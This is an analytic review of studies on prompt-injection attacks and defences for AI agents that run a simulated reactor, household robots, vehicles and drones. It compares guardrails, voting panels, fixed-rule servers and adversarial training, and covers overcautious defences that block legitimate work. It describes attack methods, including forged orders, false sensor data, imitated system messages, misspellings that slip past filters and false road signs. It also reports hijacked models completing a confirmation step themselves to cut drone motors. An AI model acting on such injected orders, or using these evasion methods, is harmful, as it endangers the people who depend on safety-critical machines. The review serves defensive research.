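In the NRT-Bench replay, the average correlation between two models is only about 0.07. This could be because the models have different weaknesses or because the losses are mostly noise. Lee and colleagues haven't reported repeat runs of the same model, which would help distinguish the two explanations. A correlation of, say, 0.6 between repeat runs would be good evidence that the models have different weaknesses, while a correlation of about 0.07 would mean the losses were mostly noise. The repeated battles by Jain and colleagues suggest that models do have some stable weaknesses of their own, at least in office tasks.

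### A panel in which every model must agree

Lee and colleagues suggest taking advantage of the differences between models by using a panel, which would let an action go ahead only if all four models independently allowed it. Since no recorded session succeeded against all four, they calculate that the panel would have an attack success rate of 0%. They describe this as an upper bound on the benefit and list practical problems including cost, delay and attacks that transfer between models.

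Even taken at face value, zero losses in 149 sessions is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.5%. And the panel might not need four models. For two models with loss rates p₁ and p₂, the chance that both lose the same session is

p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their losses. With rates of 11.4% each, this gives 1.3% if the losses are independent, 2.0% if the correlation is 0.07 and 6.4% if it is 0.5. By the reasoning that gives 0% for four models, a pair would already bring the average rate down to about 1.9%. Most of the calculated benefit comes from the second model, and it depends heavily on the correlation staying low.

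Other research suggests that the correlation could be higher elsewhere. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. It also cites a study of code written by twelve LLMs, in which a vote among five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have with independent failures. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models make more similar errors, even when they come from different companies. The four NRT-Bench defenders are small, so a panel of stronger models might be less diverse. However, these studies concern ordinary mistakes, and susceptibility to attack may follow a different pattern.

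A larger problem is that the replay never tested a vote. Each model ran the plant alone, and a model that survived a session may never have considered the action that caused another model's loss. Suppose GPT-5.4 mini accepts a false order to cut auxiliary feedwater, while Haiku asks for more details until the messages run out. The calculation counts Haiku as a vote against the cut, but Haiku might approve it if the panel asked and a fellow operator gave a confident justification.

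Alotaibi and Ahmed draw the same distinction for their safeguards. Results from attacking each safeguard separately, the safeguards' joint failures on the same inputs, and results from attacking the assembled system are different quantities, and none reliably predicts the others. In their experiments, wherever the data were precise enough to tell, more attacks got through the assembled system than estimates built from the individual safeguards had implied.

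Alotaibi and Ahmed also estimated that the assembled system would refuse 60% of harmless requests, but it refused 83%. A system that stops a request whenever any safeguard objects accumulates every safeguard's false alarms. These figures don't transfer to NRT-Bench, because the safeguards are not control-room operators, but a panel that must agree unanimously would also tend to block harmless actions. A chatbot's false refusal is annoying, but a plant with a coolant leak may need emergency injection. If the panel can't agree to it, the plant could be lost even though no one proposed a harmful action.

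Some direct evidence suggests that committees of models can resist prompt injection. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence* (2026) tested LLMs that grade text, where an adaptive attack succeeded up to 73.8% of the time against a single model. Committees lowered the success rate to 39.4% with three models and 26.8% with five, but the attack still succeeded 19.3% of the time against seven. Committees from a single model family improved much less. These committees voted instead of requiring unanimity, so a unanimous panel should be harder to push into a harmful approval.

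### An attacker who knows about the panel

The recorded attacker was trying to beat one crew. An attacker facing a panel would look for messages that work on all four models, and could use each refusal to identify which model was still blocking the attack. Fixed messages often fail on a new model, but attack methods may transfer better. In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026), an attack program learned which kinds of instruction to combine against one model, then attacked another without retraining. It kept 86% to 98% of the same-model success rate in the two comparisons the paper highlights. Both targets, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-70B, are old models, and the program attacked them one at a time.

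False facts could be especially effective because they don't rely on a quirk of one model. If all four models read the same false sensor bulletin and have no other evidence about the sensor, they may all accept it even if their reasoning is sound. A separate pressure reading would help catch the error, but adding models from more companies wouldn't help much.

The attacker could also exploit the unanimity rule. Lee and colleagues worry that an attacker might identify and target the weakest member of the panel. An attacker has to persuade every member to get a harmful action approved, but only one to block a necessary action. During a coolant leak, a forged warning that the injection pump is unsafe would have to convince only one of the four models, and each model added to the panel would give the attacker another chance.

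## Experiments that switch defences on and off

The panel exists only as a calculation, but Lee and colleagues tested two other defences against the live attacker: a stack of guardrails and the safety advisor. With the guardrails on, GPT-5.4 mini lost the plant less often and Claude Haiku 4.5 slightly more often. They conclude that nobody can certify a guardrail without naming the model it protects. That may well be true, but their results are noisy, and the effect of each defence varies as much within one model as between the two.

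### Ten guardrails and an advisor

Each guardrail can allow, change or block what it checks, and it logs a reason. They fall into five groups:

- **Source.** One guardrail compares a message's signature with the list accepted on that channel.
- **Authority.** A policy gate compares the sender's role with the level of the action. A two-person rule covers high-level actions, and another guardrail gives the safety advisor its own channel for vetoes.
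- **Procedure.** One guardrail requires operators to cite a procedure. Another requires disclosure when someone escalates a matter as urgent.
- **Locks.** One lock blocks attempts to silence forbidden alarms or bypass safety systems, and another prevents changes to procedure documents.
- **Rate.** One guardrail limits how many messages each sender can send.

The tenth layer is a composite setting that switches on the other nine. Lee and colleagues report results only for the full stack and for no stack, so readers can't tell which guardrail matters. Even without the stack, the plant keeps its approval console and its table of authority levels, and the table largely duplicates the lock on forbidden alarms.

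The safety advisor has four levels of authority. It can be absent, report its opinion without a veto, have a veto that the senior reactor operator may override with a documented reason, or have a final veto. Lee and colleagues tested only the first two.

### The effect in each configuration

The table shows how often the plant lost a safety function. Each percentage comes from about 72 sessions.

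| Start | Advisor | GPT-5.4 mini: guardrails off | on | Claude Haiku 4.5: guardrails off | on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady operation | absent | 26.4% | 20.8% | 38.2% | 33.3% |
| Steady operation | present | 18.1% | 1.4% | 33.3% | 43.1% |
| Coolant leak | absent | 23.6% | 29.2% | 40.8% | 44.4% |
| Coolant leak | present | 40.3% | 29.2% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

On average, the guardrails lowered GPT-5.4 mini's rate by 6.9 percentage points, from 27.1% to 20.2%, and raised Claude Haiku 4.5's by 2.1 points, from 36.4% to 38.5%. The 95% intervals for these changes run from a fall of about 14 points to no change for GPT-5.4 mini, and from a fall of 6 points to a rise of 10 for Haiku. The increase for Haiku is therefore weak evidence that guardrails raise its rate. If the guardrails had the same effect on both models, the average changes would differ by at least this much about 9% of the time.

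In Lee and colleagues' table, the direction of the effect varies with the configuration for both GPT-5.4 mini and Haiku. For GPT-5.4 mini, the guardrails lowered the rate in three configurations but raised it by 5.6 points in the leak scenario without an advisor. For Haiku, they lowered the rate in one configuration, raised it in two and made no difference in the fourth. Lee and colleagues nevertheless write that the direction depends on the model and not on the configuration. Their text omits the rise for GPT-5.4 mini because they report the 11.1-point fall from the leak scenario with an advisor as the result for the one without.

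The advisor's effect also changes direction within one model. Without guardrails, adding the advisor cut GPT-5.4 mini's rate from 26.4% to 18.1% in steady operation but raised it from 23.6% to 40.3% during the leak. An extra reviewer might slow down a crew that needs to act quickly, or might give bad advice itself. The rise could also be partly luck, because a gap that large would arise by chance 3% to 5% of the time and the table allows 16 comparisons in which a single defence changes.

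The advisor lowered the rate by about 3 percentage points for both models, averaged over the four pairs of configurations. The paper's claim that the advisor helps one model and hurts the other is based on a single pair, steady operation with guardrails. There the advisor cut GPT-5.4 mini's rate from 20.8% to 1.4% and raised Haiku's from 33.3% to 43.1%. The fall for GPT-5.4 mini is unlikely to be due to chance. The rise for Haiku is 7 sessions out of 72, and chance would produce a gap of that size about 23% of the time.

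### 1.4% against 43.1%

With both defences on in steady operation, GPT-5.4 mini lost the plant in 1 session and Haiku in 31. Lee and colleagues highlight this thirtyfold gap but caution that it comes from a single run and needs repeating. The attacker also wrote new messages for each model, although the caption calls the workload identical.

For GPT-5.4 mini, the two defences worked much better together than separately. The advisor alone cut the share of sessions ending in a loss from 26.4% to 18.1%, the guardrails alone cut it to 20.8%, and both together cut it to 1.4%. If each defence had cut the rate by the same proportion in combination as it did alone, the combined rate would have been about 14%. The guardrail that gives the advisor a veto channel may explain the difference. Lee and colleagues say that the advisor running on GPT-5.4 mini vetoed spoofed requests, although an advisor at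 the tested level isn't supposed to have a veto. Perhaps the full stack gave it one. If so, the advisor was more powerful in the configurations with guardrails than in those without.

They offer two explanations for Haiku's high rate. The first is that guardrails react only to recognisable structures, such as action requests and procedure citations, and Haiku put more of its harmful output in ordinary prose. But in steady operation only the operators' actions can cause a loss, and the simulator rates every action, however the operators phrase their messages. This explanation also fails to show why guardrails would make results worse rather than merely have no effect.

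The second explanation is that the Haiku advisor approved many of the spoofed requests that the GPT-5.4 mini advisor vetoed. This is more plausible, because the advisor runs on the same model as the operators. But the paper doesn't report how many such requests it approved, and the advisor lowered Haiku's rate in the other three pairs of configurations.

Neither explanation addresses the signature check. The attacker begins without a valid signature, so a strict check should have stopped most of its messages before any operator read them. Haiku still lost the plant in 38.5% of sessions with every guardrail on. Either the attacker found signatures that worked, or the check let unsigned messages through in some form, or many losses had little to do with the messages. A count of blocked messages would settle this, but the paper's main text doesn't give one.

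### Six guardrails for a household robot

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, measured how much a defence hinders legitimate work, which NRT-Bench does not measure. They attached six published guardrails, some in several versions, to the same simulated household robot. The robot's planner received 300 safe instructions and 300 unsafe ones, and five jailbreak methods disguised the unsafe ones. The table shows the results for five set-ups with GPT-4o as the planner. Running time is relative to the unguarded robot.

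| Guardrail | How it decides | Harm done under attack | Safe requests stopped | Safe tasks completed | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.7% | – | 64.8% | 1.0 |
| AgentSpec | fixed rules, before each action | 35.6% | 3.4% | 63.8% | 1.03 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | trained classifier, reads the plan | 21.2% | 21.7% | 53.0% | about 1 |
| EMBGuard | trained classifier, reads the plan | 19.6% | 31.1% | 45.8% | about 1 |
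| RoboSafe | LLM-based rules, before each action | 5.8% | 91.0% | 11.3% | 4.45 |

RoboSafe had by far the lowest harm, but it intervened in 93% of unsafe episodes and 91% of safe ones, so it hardly distinguished between them. Llama Guard did much better when it read only the instruction, before the robot had made a plan. Used this way, it intervened in 60% of unsafe episodes and under 3% of safe ones, and harm fell to 20.1%.

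That result may not carry over to a control room. Many of the household requests describe an obvious danger, such as starting a fire, but an order to close a valve doesn't.

AgentSpec's fixed rules took almost no time and rarely disturbed safe work, but they did not intervene in about 80% of unsafe episodes. RoboSafe's checks, which ask an LLM to reason about every action, took about 23 seconds per task. MADRA, in which several LLM agents debate each instruction, took about 10 seconds. Delays of this length are acceptable for a household robot but may be too long for an operator in the first moments of an accident.

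Giving the two trained classifiers the robot's camera image as well as the text made them worse at stopping attacks. EMBGuard missed 33% of attacks when given only the instruction and 64% when also given the image. Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary household scenery dilutes the warning signs in the text. The image also reduced false alarms, so it seems to have made the classifiers less likely to flag instructions in general, whether harmful or not.

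Wang and colleagues repeated the tests with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the planner. The classifiers that read only the instruction missed almost the same share of attacks as before, but MADRA's miss rate rose from 22% to 48%. Wang and colleagues attribute this increase to attacks that adapt to each planner. However, one of the two attacks they name only adds a fabricated context to the instruction, and MADRA's miss rate for that attack rose from 30% to 61%. Whatever the cause, a guardrail built from LLM agents performed worse when the planner changed, which supports Lee and colleagues' general point better than their own averages do.

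The attackers in this benchmark targeted the planner and did not adapt to the guardrails. An attacker who studied a particular guardrail would probably get past it more often.

### Rules that the model can't argue with

An attacker may persuade an LLM-based check but can't persuade fixed rules in ordinary software, provided that the software sits between the model and the machine. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) compared nine defences meant to stop a model from revealing secrets. An adaptive attacker eventually broke every defence that relied on the model to protect itself. A filter in the application's code, which checked each reply before it was sent, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Blocking a secret is easier than blocking an unsafe valve command, though, because the filter can be given the exact text to block, and that text stays the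 same in all circumstances.

In *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness*, Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) apply fixed rules to drones. Their server runs every command from the LLM through the same sequence of checks. It verifies the client's permissions, limits the rate of commands, and compares altitude, speed and position with fixed bounds, including a permitted flying zone. For the most dangerous commands, such as cutting the motors, the server also returns a single-use code with a description of the consequences, and the client must resend the command with that code to confirm it.

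The server handled all 29 cases in an adversarial test suite as specified. In four of them the correct response was to allow the command, so a server that refused everything would have failed those four. But Ramos Silva and Burke wrote the cases themselves, and six are regression tests for faults that an earlier review found. They say the result shows that the guard behaves as specified in every case they could think of, and they do not present it as an assurance of security.

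Tests with live models exposed a weakness in the confirmation step. In one mission, the model received a message with a forged authorisation that told it to cut the motors and climb to 5,000 metres. The server rejected the forged code and the climb every time. Some models kept trying, received a genuine confirmation code from the server, and used it to cut the simulated drone's motors. They included one model with 4 billion parameters and one with 235 billion. The confirmation step catches accidental commands, but a model that has accepted the attacker's goal can complete the confirmation itself. Ramos Silva and Burke conclude that the second approval should reach the server by a route the model can't use. The same concern applies to a two-person rule if copies of one LLM fill both roles.

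The bounds on altitude, speed and position held throughout, and no drone left the permitted zone in 110 trials designed to make one leave. The checks took a median of 0.12 milliseconds per command, under 0.1% of the usual round-trip time. Eight of the eleven models completed at least 90% of the ordinary flying missions with the checks in place. The study had no comparison without the checks, so it doesn't show whether the checks caused any missions to fail.

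Fixed bounds also depend on correct measurements. Ramos Silva and Burke report that five times during development, confusion between ways of measuring altitude turned "20 m above home" into a command to fly underground. An attacker could try to cause that kind of error deliberately.

### When the gate reads the same false data

Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, tested exactly this in a simulated electricity network with 26 solar installations. An agent asks to let some of them export more power. This raises the local voltage, which must stay within 5% of its nominal value. A safety gate, which is a guardrail that uses a model of the network's physics, approves the request if

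estimated voltage now + predicted rise ≤ upper limit

The estimate combines measurements from across the network, and a statistical test checks for inconsistent readings. The attacker controls the data that the solar installations report. Few other measurements overlap with these data, so the attacker can shift the estimate by changing the data slightly. Typically, the largest change to any reported solar voltage was about half a percent.

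In this test, the gate rejected 99% of the unsafe requests when it received no false data, but approved 95% of them when it did. The gate contained no LLM. Its calculations were correct but used false data, as a control-room crew's might after the crew accepted the false sensor bulletin. None of NRT-Bench's ten guardrails appears to check a message's claims against an independent reading.

A stricter limit didn't solve the problem. Lowering it by 0.5% still let 71% of unsafe requests through under attack, and made the gate reject 51% of safe ones. Xia instead added readings from up to four smart meters that the attacker doesn't control. The new gate approves a request only if the old one does and, at each meter,

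measured voltage now + predicted rise ≤ upper limit

The gate then carries out part of the request and checks that the voltage responds as predicted. It approved 3.1% of unsafe requests under attack. It also rejected 22% of safe requests, up from 3%, but Xia had chosen requests that would bring the voltage within 1% of the limit. The meter check rejected 56% of the safe requests closest to the limit and only 1% of those furthest from it.

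How the gate used the readings mattered as much as whether it had them. When Xia fed the same four readings into the original estimate, the false data largely outweighed them. The estimate-based gate approved 32% of unsafe requests and the direct check approved 8%, after both were calibrated on other cases to reject the same share of safe requests.

Xia also let the attacker adapt to each gate, which revealed a flaw in the new one. The new gate predicted the rise partly from the output that the solar installations reported. When the attacker reported that they were already near full power, the predicted rise was small, and 87% of unsafe requests got through. Xia changed the calculation to use the export limits that the operator had set. Adapted attacks then got 20% of unsafe requests through the repaired gate, compared with 78% through the gate whose estimate included the meter readings.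 The 3.1% result therefore applies to an attacker who hasn't studied the gate.

Xia put Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 in the agent's role and gave them access to the meters. Even without an enforced gate, they read the meters in 89% to 100% of episodes, and none of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests under false data broke the voltage limit. They were more cautious than necessary on safe requests, releasing 68% to 76% of the power requested, while a simple script behind the new gate released 96%.

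An injected note saying that verification wasn't required weakened this habit. Haiku approved two unsafe requests without reading a meter, and Sonnet approved one after reading meters in the wrong places. Opus approved none. The enforced gate blocked all three approvals.

In a further test, Haiku and Sonnet could call the gate themselves. Haiku did so in 93% of episodes and Sonnet in all of them. Making the gate compulsory didn't reduce violations, which went from 10 to 12 of 164 unsafe requests for Haiku and from 11 to 14 for Sonnet. Nearly all the remaining violations were requests that the gate had wrongly approved, mostly because the network's records listed equipment on the wrong electrical phase. For a script that never called the gate, requiring it removed all 72 violations but also stopped the script from releasing any power. A better gate would therefore help more than a stricter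 requirement if the model already checks reliably. An operator who can't be sure that the model will keep checking still needs the requirement.

Xia designed the new gate and tested it on one network, with one model family and with attackers who didn't adapt to the agents' own checks. The comparison between gates is more informative than the exact rates because every gate received the same requests and meter readings.

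### Training on more attacks

Developers can also try to make the model itself more resistant by running an automated attacker against it, keeping the injections that work, and training the model to ignore them. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that a more successful attacker may not produce a better defence.

They compared two attack tools, RL-Hammer and the one introduced in *PISmith* (2026). Both use reinforcement learning, in which an attacking LLM writes many injections and becomes more likely to repeat those that succeed. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of 560 practice tasks and collected 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. PISmith also did slightly better against Llama-3.1-8B.

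He and colleagues then trained both models on each collection in two ways. Imitation training has the model copy correct actions recorded earlier. Reinforcement learning rewards it for finishing the user's task without following the injection. They tested the trained models on 40 new office-style tasks with three unfamiliar attacks. The table shows how many tasks the most successful attack hijacked, and the share of ordinary tasks each model completed without an attack.

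| Model and training | Hijacked, RL-Hammer data | Hijacked, PISmith data | Ordinary tasks completed (RL-Hammer / PISmith) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 54.6% / 60.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 49.5% / 53.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 29.9% / 25.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 15.5% / 16.5% |

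The larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons. Two of those differences are only one or two tasks, and even the third, 19 against 11, could be due to chance. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* reports that He and colleagues chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them, which makes the rates higher than they would be on typical tasks. The results give reason to doubt that a larger number of successful attacks makes a defence better, though they don't show that extra attacks harm it.

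He and colleagues suspect that both tools kept reusing a few tricks, such as claiming that the user's task was already finished. The tools reward variety, but they measure it by wording, so an attacker can score well by rephrasing the same trick. To test this, He and colleagues had an LLM identify the strategy behind each injection and score how well the strategies found so far explained a set of unfamiliar attacks. The score stopped improving early in training for both tools. Nobody has checked the LLM's scores against human judgement. NRT-Bench's recorded sessions could also lack variety if used as training data, because they all come from one attacking model and one catalogue of strategies.

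Training also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Llama-3.1-8B completed, from 40.2% to as little as 15.5%. He and colleagues suggest that a model can learn to abandon a task whenever the data contain something that looks like an instruction. An operator agent with this habit could ignore a genuine maintenance notice.

PIPETTE, a system built by He and colleagues, gives the attacking model an extra reward for a successful injection that known strategies don't explain. It also trains the defending model to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request. Qwen3-4B trained this way completed 65.0% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than the 61.9% before training. Attackers that could rewrite their injections about 250 times hijacked at most 4 of the 40 difficult tasks on each of the three models tested. The attackers used a model with only 4 billion parameters, and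 He and colleagues acknowledge that attackers with a larger budget might succeed more often.

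## Robots, vehicles and drones in simulators

The operator agents in NRT-Bench receive the attacker's words as text and choose their commands from a fixed list. A robot gives an attack more chances to fail. If the attacker puts up a sign, the camera has to capture it and the model has to read it correctly. The model then has to change its plan to suit the sign, and the plan has to become a command that the robot's controller accepts. Even then, the action fails if the object is out of reach. For an attack that must pass all four stages,

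chance of success = P(read) × P(followed, once read) × P(valid command, once followed) × P(completed, once valid)

With a 90% chance at each stage, the attack would succeed about 66% of the time.

The attempt rate measures how often the model issues the harmful command, and the success rate measures how often the robot completes the action. If the attempt rate is much higher than the success rate, the robot's limited ability is preventing harm, and a more capable robot would be more dangerous under the same attack.

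Early research tried to get valid commands from a jailbroken model. RoboPAIR (2024) adapted the PAIR method so that the target's answers also matched the robot's command format. BadRobot (2024) used spoken requests against robots that handle objects. *RIPA* (Dorzhiev, 2026) notes that RoboPAIR had a 100% success rate but used samples of only five. Five successes in five trials are compatible with a true rate as low as 57%. In both RoboPAIR and BadRobot, the attacker gives the robot orders directly. Much of the later work concerns attackers who can only leave text or false data where the robot will pick it up.

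### Attempted and completed actions in a kitchen

Nagaraja and colleagues measured the attempt rate and attack success rate (ASR) in AI2-THOR, a household simulator, with GPT-4o-mini controlling the robots. A separate program, which the injected text couldn't influence, compared the simulator's state with a checklist of the actions the attacker wanted. The attempt rate is the share of listed actions that the model tried, and the ASR is the share that the robot completed. If the list has two actions that each break an object, an ASR of 50% could mean that every run ended with one broken object or that half the runs ended with two.

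In the main task, a single robot had 30 steps to put bread, lettuce and a tomato in the fridge. Without an attack, it put away 77% of the food on average. The attacker wanted it to break a mug and an egg, except under the corrupted-task framing, where the attacker wanted it to put the food somewhere else. The attacker placed direct injections in the task description and indirect ones in the robot's list of observations. Each combination of framing and channel had five runs.

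| Framing | ASR, direct | ASR, indirect | Food put away, direct | Food put away, indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 50% | 20% | 67% | 80% |
| Authority | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| False context | 60% | 70% | 27% | 47% |
| Corrupted task | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Command format | 60% | 70% | 40% | 60% |

The attempt rate equalled the ASR in nine of the ten conditions. In the other, the indirect corrupted task, the model attempted 40% of the listed actions and the robot completed 20%. When the model tried to break something, the robot almost always broke it. This may be partly because the software converts the model's free text into valid simulator commands, for attackers and legitimate users alike. Breaking an egg is also a single command in AI2-THOR, whereas a real arm has to find and grip the egg first.

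Each percentage is based on ten actions, two in each of five runs, so the difference between 60% and 70% is one broken object. Even the gap between 50% and 20% for plain instructions could easily be due to chance, so it is only weak evidence that the model gives less weight to orders in its observations.

The effect on the robot's own work is clearer. Under the authority framing, it put away no food in any of the ten runs. It usually turned to the attacker's goal almost immediately, and Nagaraja and colleagues suggest it broke only one of the two objects because it hadn't yet seen where the other was. Under the false-context framing, it looked around first and went back to the food after breaking things. Under the corrupted-task framing, it also left all the food out, because it treated the fridge as unusable but mostly failed to carry out the alternative. That framing has the lowest ASR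 in the table, but an attacker who only wanted to stop the robot from putting food away would have succeeded every time.

Indirect injections, which reached the robot through its observations, were less effective than direct ones at causing a longer chain of harmful actions. One goal, shutting a knife in the microwave, takes four steps, so a robot that only picked up the knife would score 25%. The robot completed 5% to 25% of the steps after an indirect injection, depending on the framing, and 35% to 60% after a direct one. Only the direct injection reached the planner, where it could become part of the plan. The paper classifies 19 of these 30 runs as having achieved the attacker's goal. But the robot completed only 36 steps in total, enough for at most nine full sequences, so the 19 must include runs that stopped partway.

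Nagaraja and colleagues tried the authority and false-context framings on two more tasks. In one, the robot had to put away a plate, a bowl and the mug that the attacker wanted broken. It broke the mug before putting it away in 19 of 20 runs, which made the task impossible to finish. In the other, the robot had to slice four items, including the egg. The ASR rose to between 80% and 90%, probably because the task took the robot past the egg anyway. AI2-THOR lets a robot slice an egg that is already broken, so robots with the false-context injection in their observations completed 90% of the slicing, compared with 63% for robots that weren't attacked. In a real kitchen, breaking the egg would have limited them to 75%.

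### Text and false readings through the sensors

The kitchen robots received the injected text directly, so the study skipped the first stage, reading. Dorzhiev included that stage for a small wheeled robot, using the physics simulator Gazebo and ROS 2, common software that carries messages between a robot's parts. The robot reads a label on an object, and the model tells it to drive to zone A or zone B. Each attack label names zone A, then adds text meant to redirect the robot to zone B. The attack succeeds if the robot starts moving towards zone B. The table gives success rates for three wordings, each tested 100 times per model.

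| Defender model | Explicit override | Imitation system message | Imitation prompt markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99% | 93% | 61% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Dorzhiev concludes that a larger model isn't necessarily more robust and recommends at least 100 runs for every attack. The first conclusion seems right for these models, although they come from several families and differ in more than size. The advice on sample size is less useful because the models ran at temperature 0, where they nearly always give the same answer to the same input, and 12 of the 15 results are exactly 0% or 100%. A hundred runs measure one wording precisely but provide little evidence about other wordings of the same idea. The 61% is a low estimate because 15 of those runs timed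 out and counted as failures; among the runs that produced an answer, the rate was about 72%.

A more basic limit of the design is that the robot normally gets its orders from the label. In runs without an attack, it drives to zone A because that order is on the label. Anyone who can replace the label could write "zone B" instead, and the robot would be right to obey. The rates therefore show which of two conflicting orders the models followed. A robot that took orders from labels would need some way to check who had written them.

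Passing an attack through a perception system doesn't always weaken it. Dorzhiev had a synthetic voice read out the three wordings and a speech recogniser transcribe them for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The recogniser got 92% of the words wrong in the version with imitation markers, yet that attack succeeded in 29 of 30 runs, compared with 61% for the original text. The transcription had turned the markers into ordinary words but left the order readable. However, the test used only one recording of each attack and no factory noise.

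The last channel used false distance readings. Software on the robot turns its laser scanner readings into a short description of its surroundings, which goes into the model's system prompt. In 90 trials with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, fabricated obstacles made the robot turn or stop every time. Most of these successes aren't errors of judgement, because a robot should stop when every sensor reports an obstacle. In one version, though, the way ahead was clear and the robot still stopped. The attacker needs access to the robot's internal messages, and Dorzhiev acknowledges that someone with that access could drive the wheels directly. False readings are harder to notice than direct control, because the logs show a robot reacting sensibly to obstacles.

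### A filter in two stages

Dorzhiev also built a two-stage filter for the text that the robot reads or hears. The first stage checks for suspicious phrases and patterns, passes any message that has none, and blocks any message that mentions both zones. Other suspicious messages go to the second stage, an LLM that classifies them as safe or malicious. The filter stopped all three wordings in the table and let through all 20 harmless commands.

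It did less well against 19 disguised attacks, each sent 30 times to a robot running on Llama-3.3-70B. The attacks succeeded in 58 of 570 trials (10.2%). All 58 successes came from two messages, one that used synonyms missing from the word list and one with unusual spelling. The first stage passed both as clean, so the LLM in the second stage never checked them. Because repeated trials of one message are similar, 2 in 19 is a better summary than 58 in 570. Its 95% interval is about 3% to 31%.

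Much of the filter's success came from the rule against mentioning both zones. For example, this rule stopped every message that posed as a routine correction from a supervisor. It would also stop a genuine correction, or an order to carry a box from one zone to the other. The test couldn't show that the rule blocks such legitimate commands, because the 20 harmless commands each mentioned a single zone. The filter doesn't check the description of the robot's surroundings, so the false distance readings would bypass it.

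### Signs that a vehicle has to read

A delivery robot could perhaps ignore written labels, but a car has to read road signs. In CHAI, Burbano and colleagues tested false signs on GPT-4o and a smaller open-weight model, InternVL2.5-8B, in three tasks. In the landing task, the model chose between an empty rooftop and a crowded one for an emergency landing. In the driving task, it chose a car's next manoeuvre from street photographs. In the tracking task, it decided whether a car was the police vehicle that a drone was looking for. The table shows the share of cases in which the model gave the attacker's preferred answer, counting only pictures that the researchers had not used to prepare the signs.

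| Job | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, false sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, false sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Driving | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Tracking | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |

The columns without a sign provide a baseline, because a model that drives poorly sometimes makes the attacker's choice unprompted. InternVL did so in a third of the driving cases, and the sign added only 18 percentage points. GPT-4o made fewer mistakes without a sign but was easier to mislead with one, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to its better reading. The attacker knew the system prompt and could practise on the same model beforehand, and so was stronger than someone who holds up a handwritten notice.

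These results cover only the model's answers. To test the resulting movement as well, Burbano and colleagues flew a simulated drone in AirSim, a flight simulator, towards two rooftops, one of them covered in debris. The drone always chose the clear roof when there was no sign, but it flew to the debris-covered roof in 92% of runs when that roof had a false sign on it. The test used only one pair of rooftops, so it shows that the attack can work despite changing angles and light during a flight, but not how often it would work elsewhere.

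They also tested printed signs on a small real vehicle whose path was blocked by another one. Given pictures from the vehicle's camera, GPT-4o ordered it to drive on in 88% of cases with the sign on the obstacle, 93% with the sign beside the road and 4% without a sign. For InternVL, the figures were 54%, 42% and 17%. In one example, GPT-4o's output included a warning that the vehicle might hit something if it moved forward, then an instruction to proceed because the sign suggested that this was safe. In another test, with a street picture, GPT-4o followed a false sign to turn left although a real stop sign was also in view.

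Burbano and colleagues reject both hiding all text from the model and checking the identity of whoever gives an instruction. An identity check can work in a household but not on a public street, where the car has no prior record of the road worker holding up a sign. They conclude that the agent has to decide whether an instruction is appropriate to the situation.

### Rejecting false signs without ignoring real ones

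Chang and colleagues built a defence that tries to make this decision. One LLM agent lists the instructions visible in the picture. A second compares them with the user's request and decides whether to follow the user or give priority to the sign. The planning agent then works from that decision. The researchers tested the defence with seven models on both helpful and misleading text. Their cases include picture editing as well as robot tasks, so the averages below may not describe robots alone.

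| Model | Misleading text followed: undefended | defended | Helpful text followed: undefended | defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 0.7% | 65.0% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.7% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.5% | 0.7% | 45.3% | 100.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.5% | 3.3% | 9.3% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.5% | 0.7% | 2.0% | 90.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 3.0% | 2.3% | 5.0% | 91.0% |
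| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 38.0% |

Without defenses, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-VL-7B resisted the misleading signs, but they also followed almost no helpful ones. A test with only misleading signs would have missed this flaw and made both models look perfect. A car that ignored signs this way would resist an attacker's sign, but it would also ignore a helpful one and drive into a roadblock.

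The defence needs both of its extra agents. When Chang and colleagues used only the agent that lists visible instructions, Gemini followed 36.0% of the misleading text, up from 5.5%, and Claude followed 29.1%, up from 11.5%. Pointing out a sign to a model seems to make the model more likely to follow it, regardless of the sign's content. With only the judging agent, Gemini and Claude followed practically no text, misleading or not.

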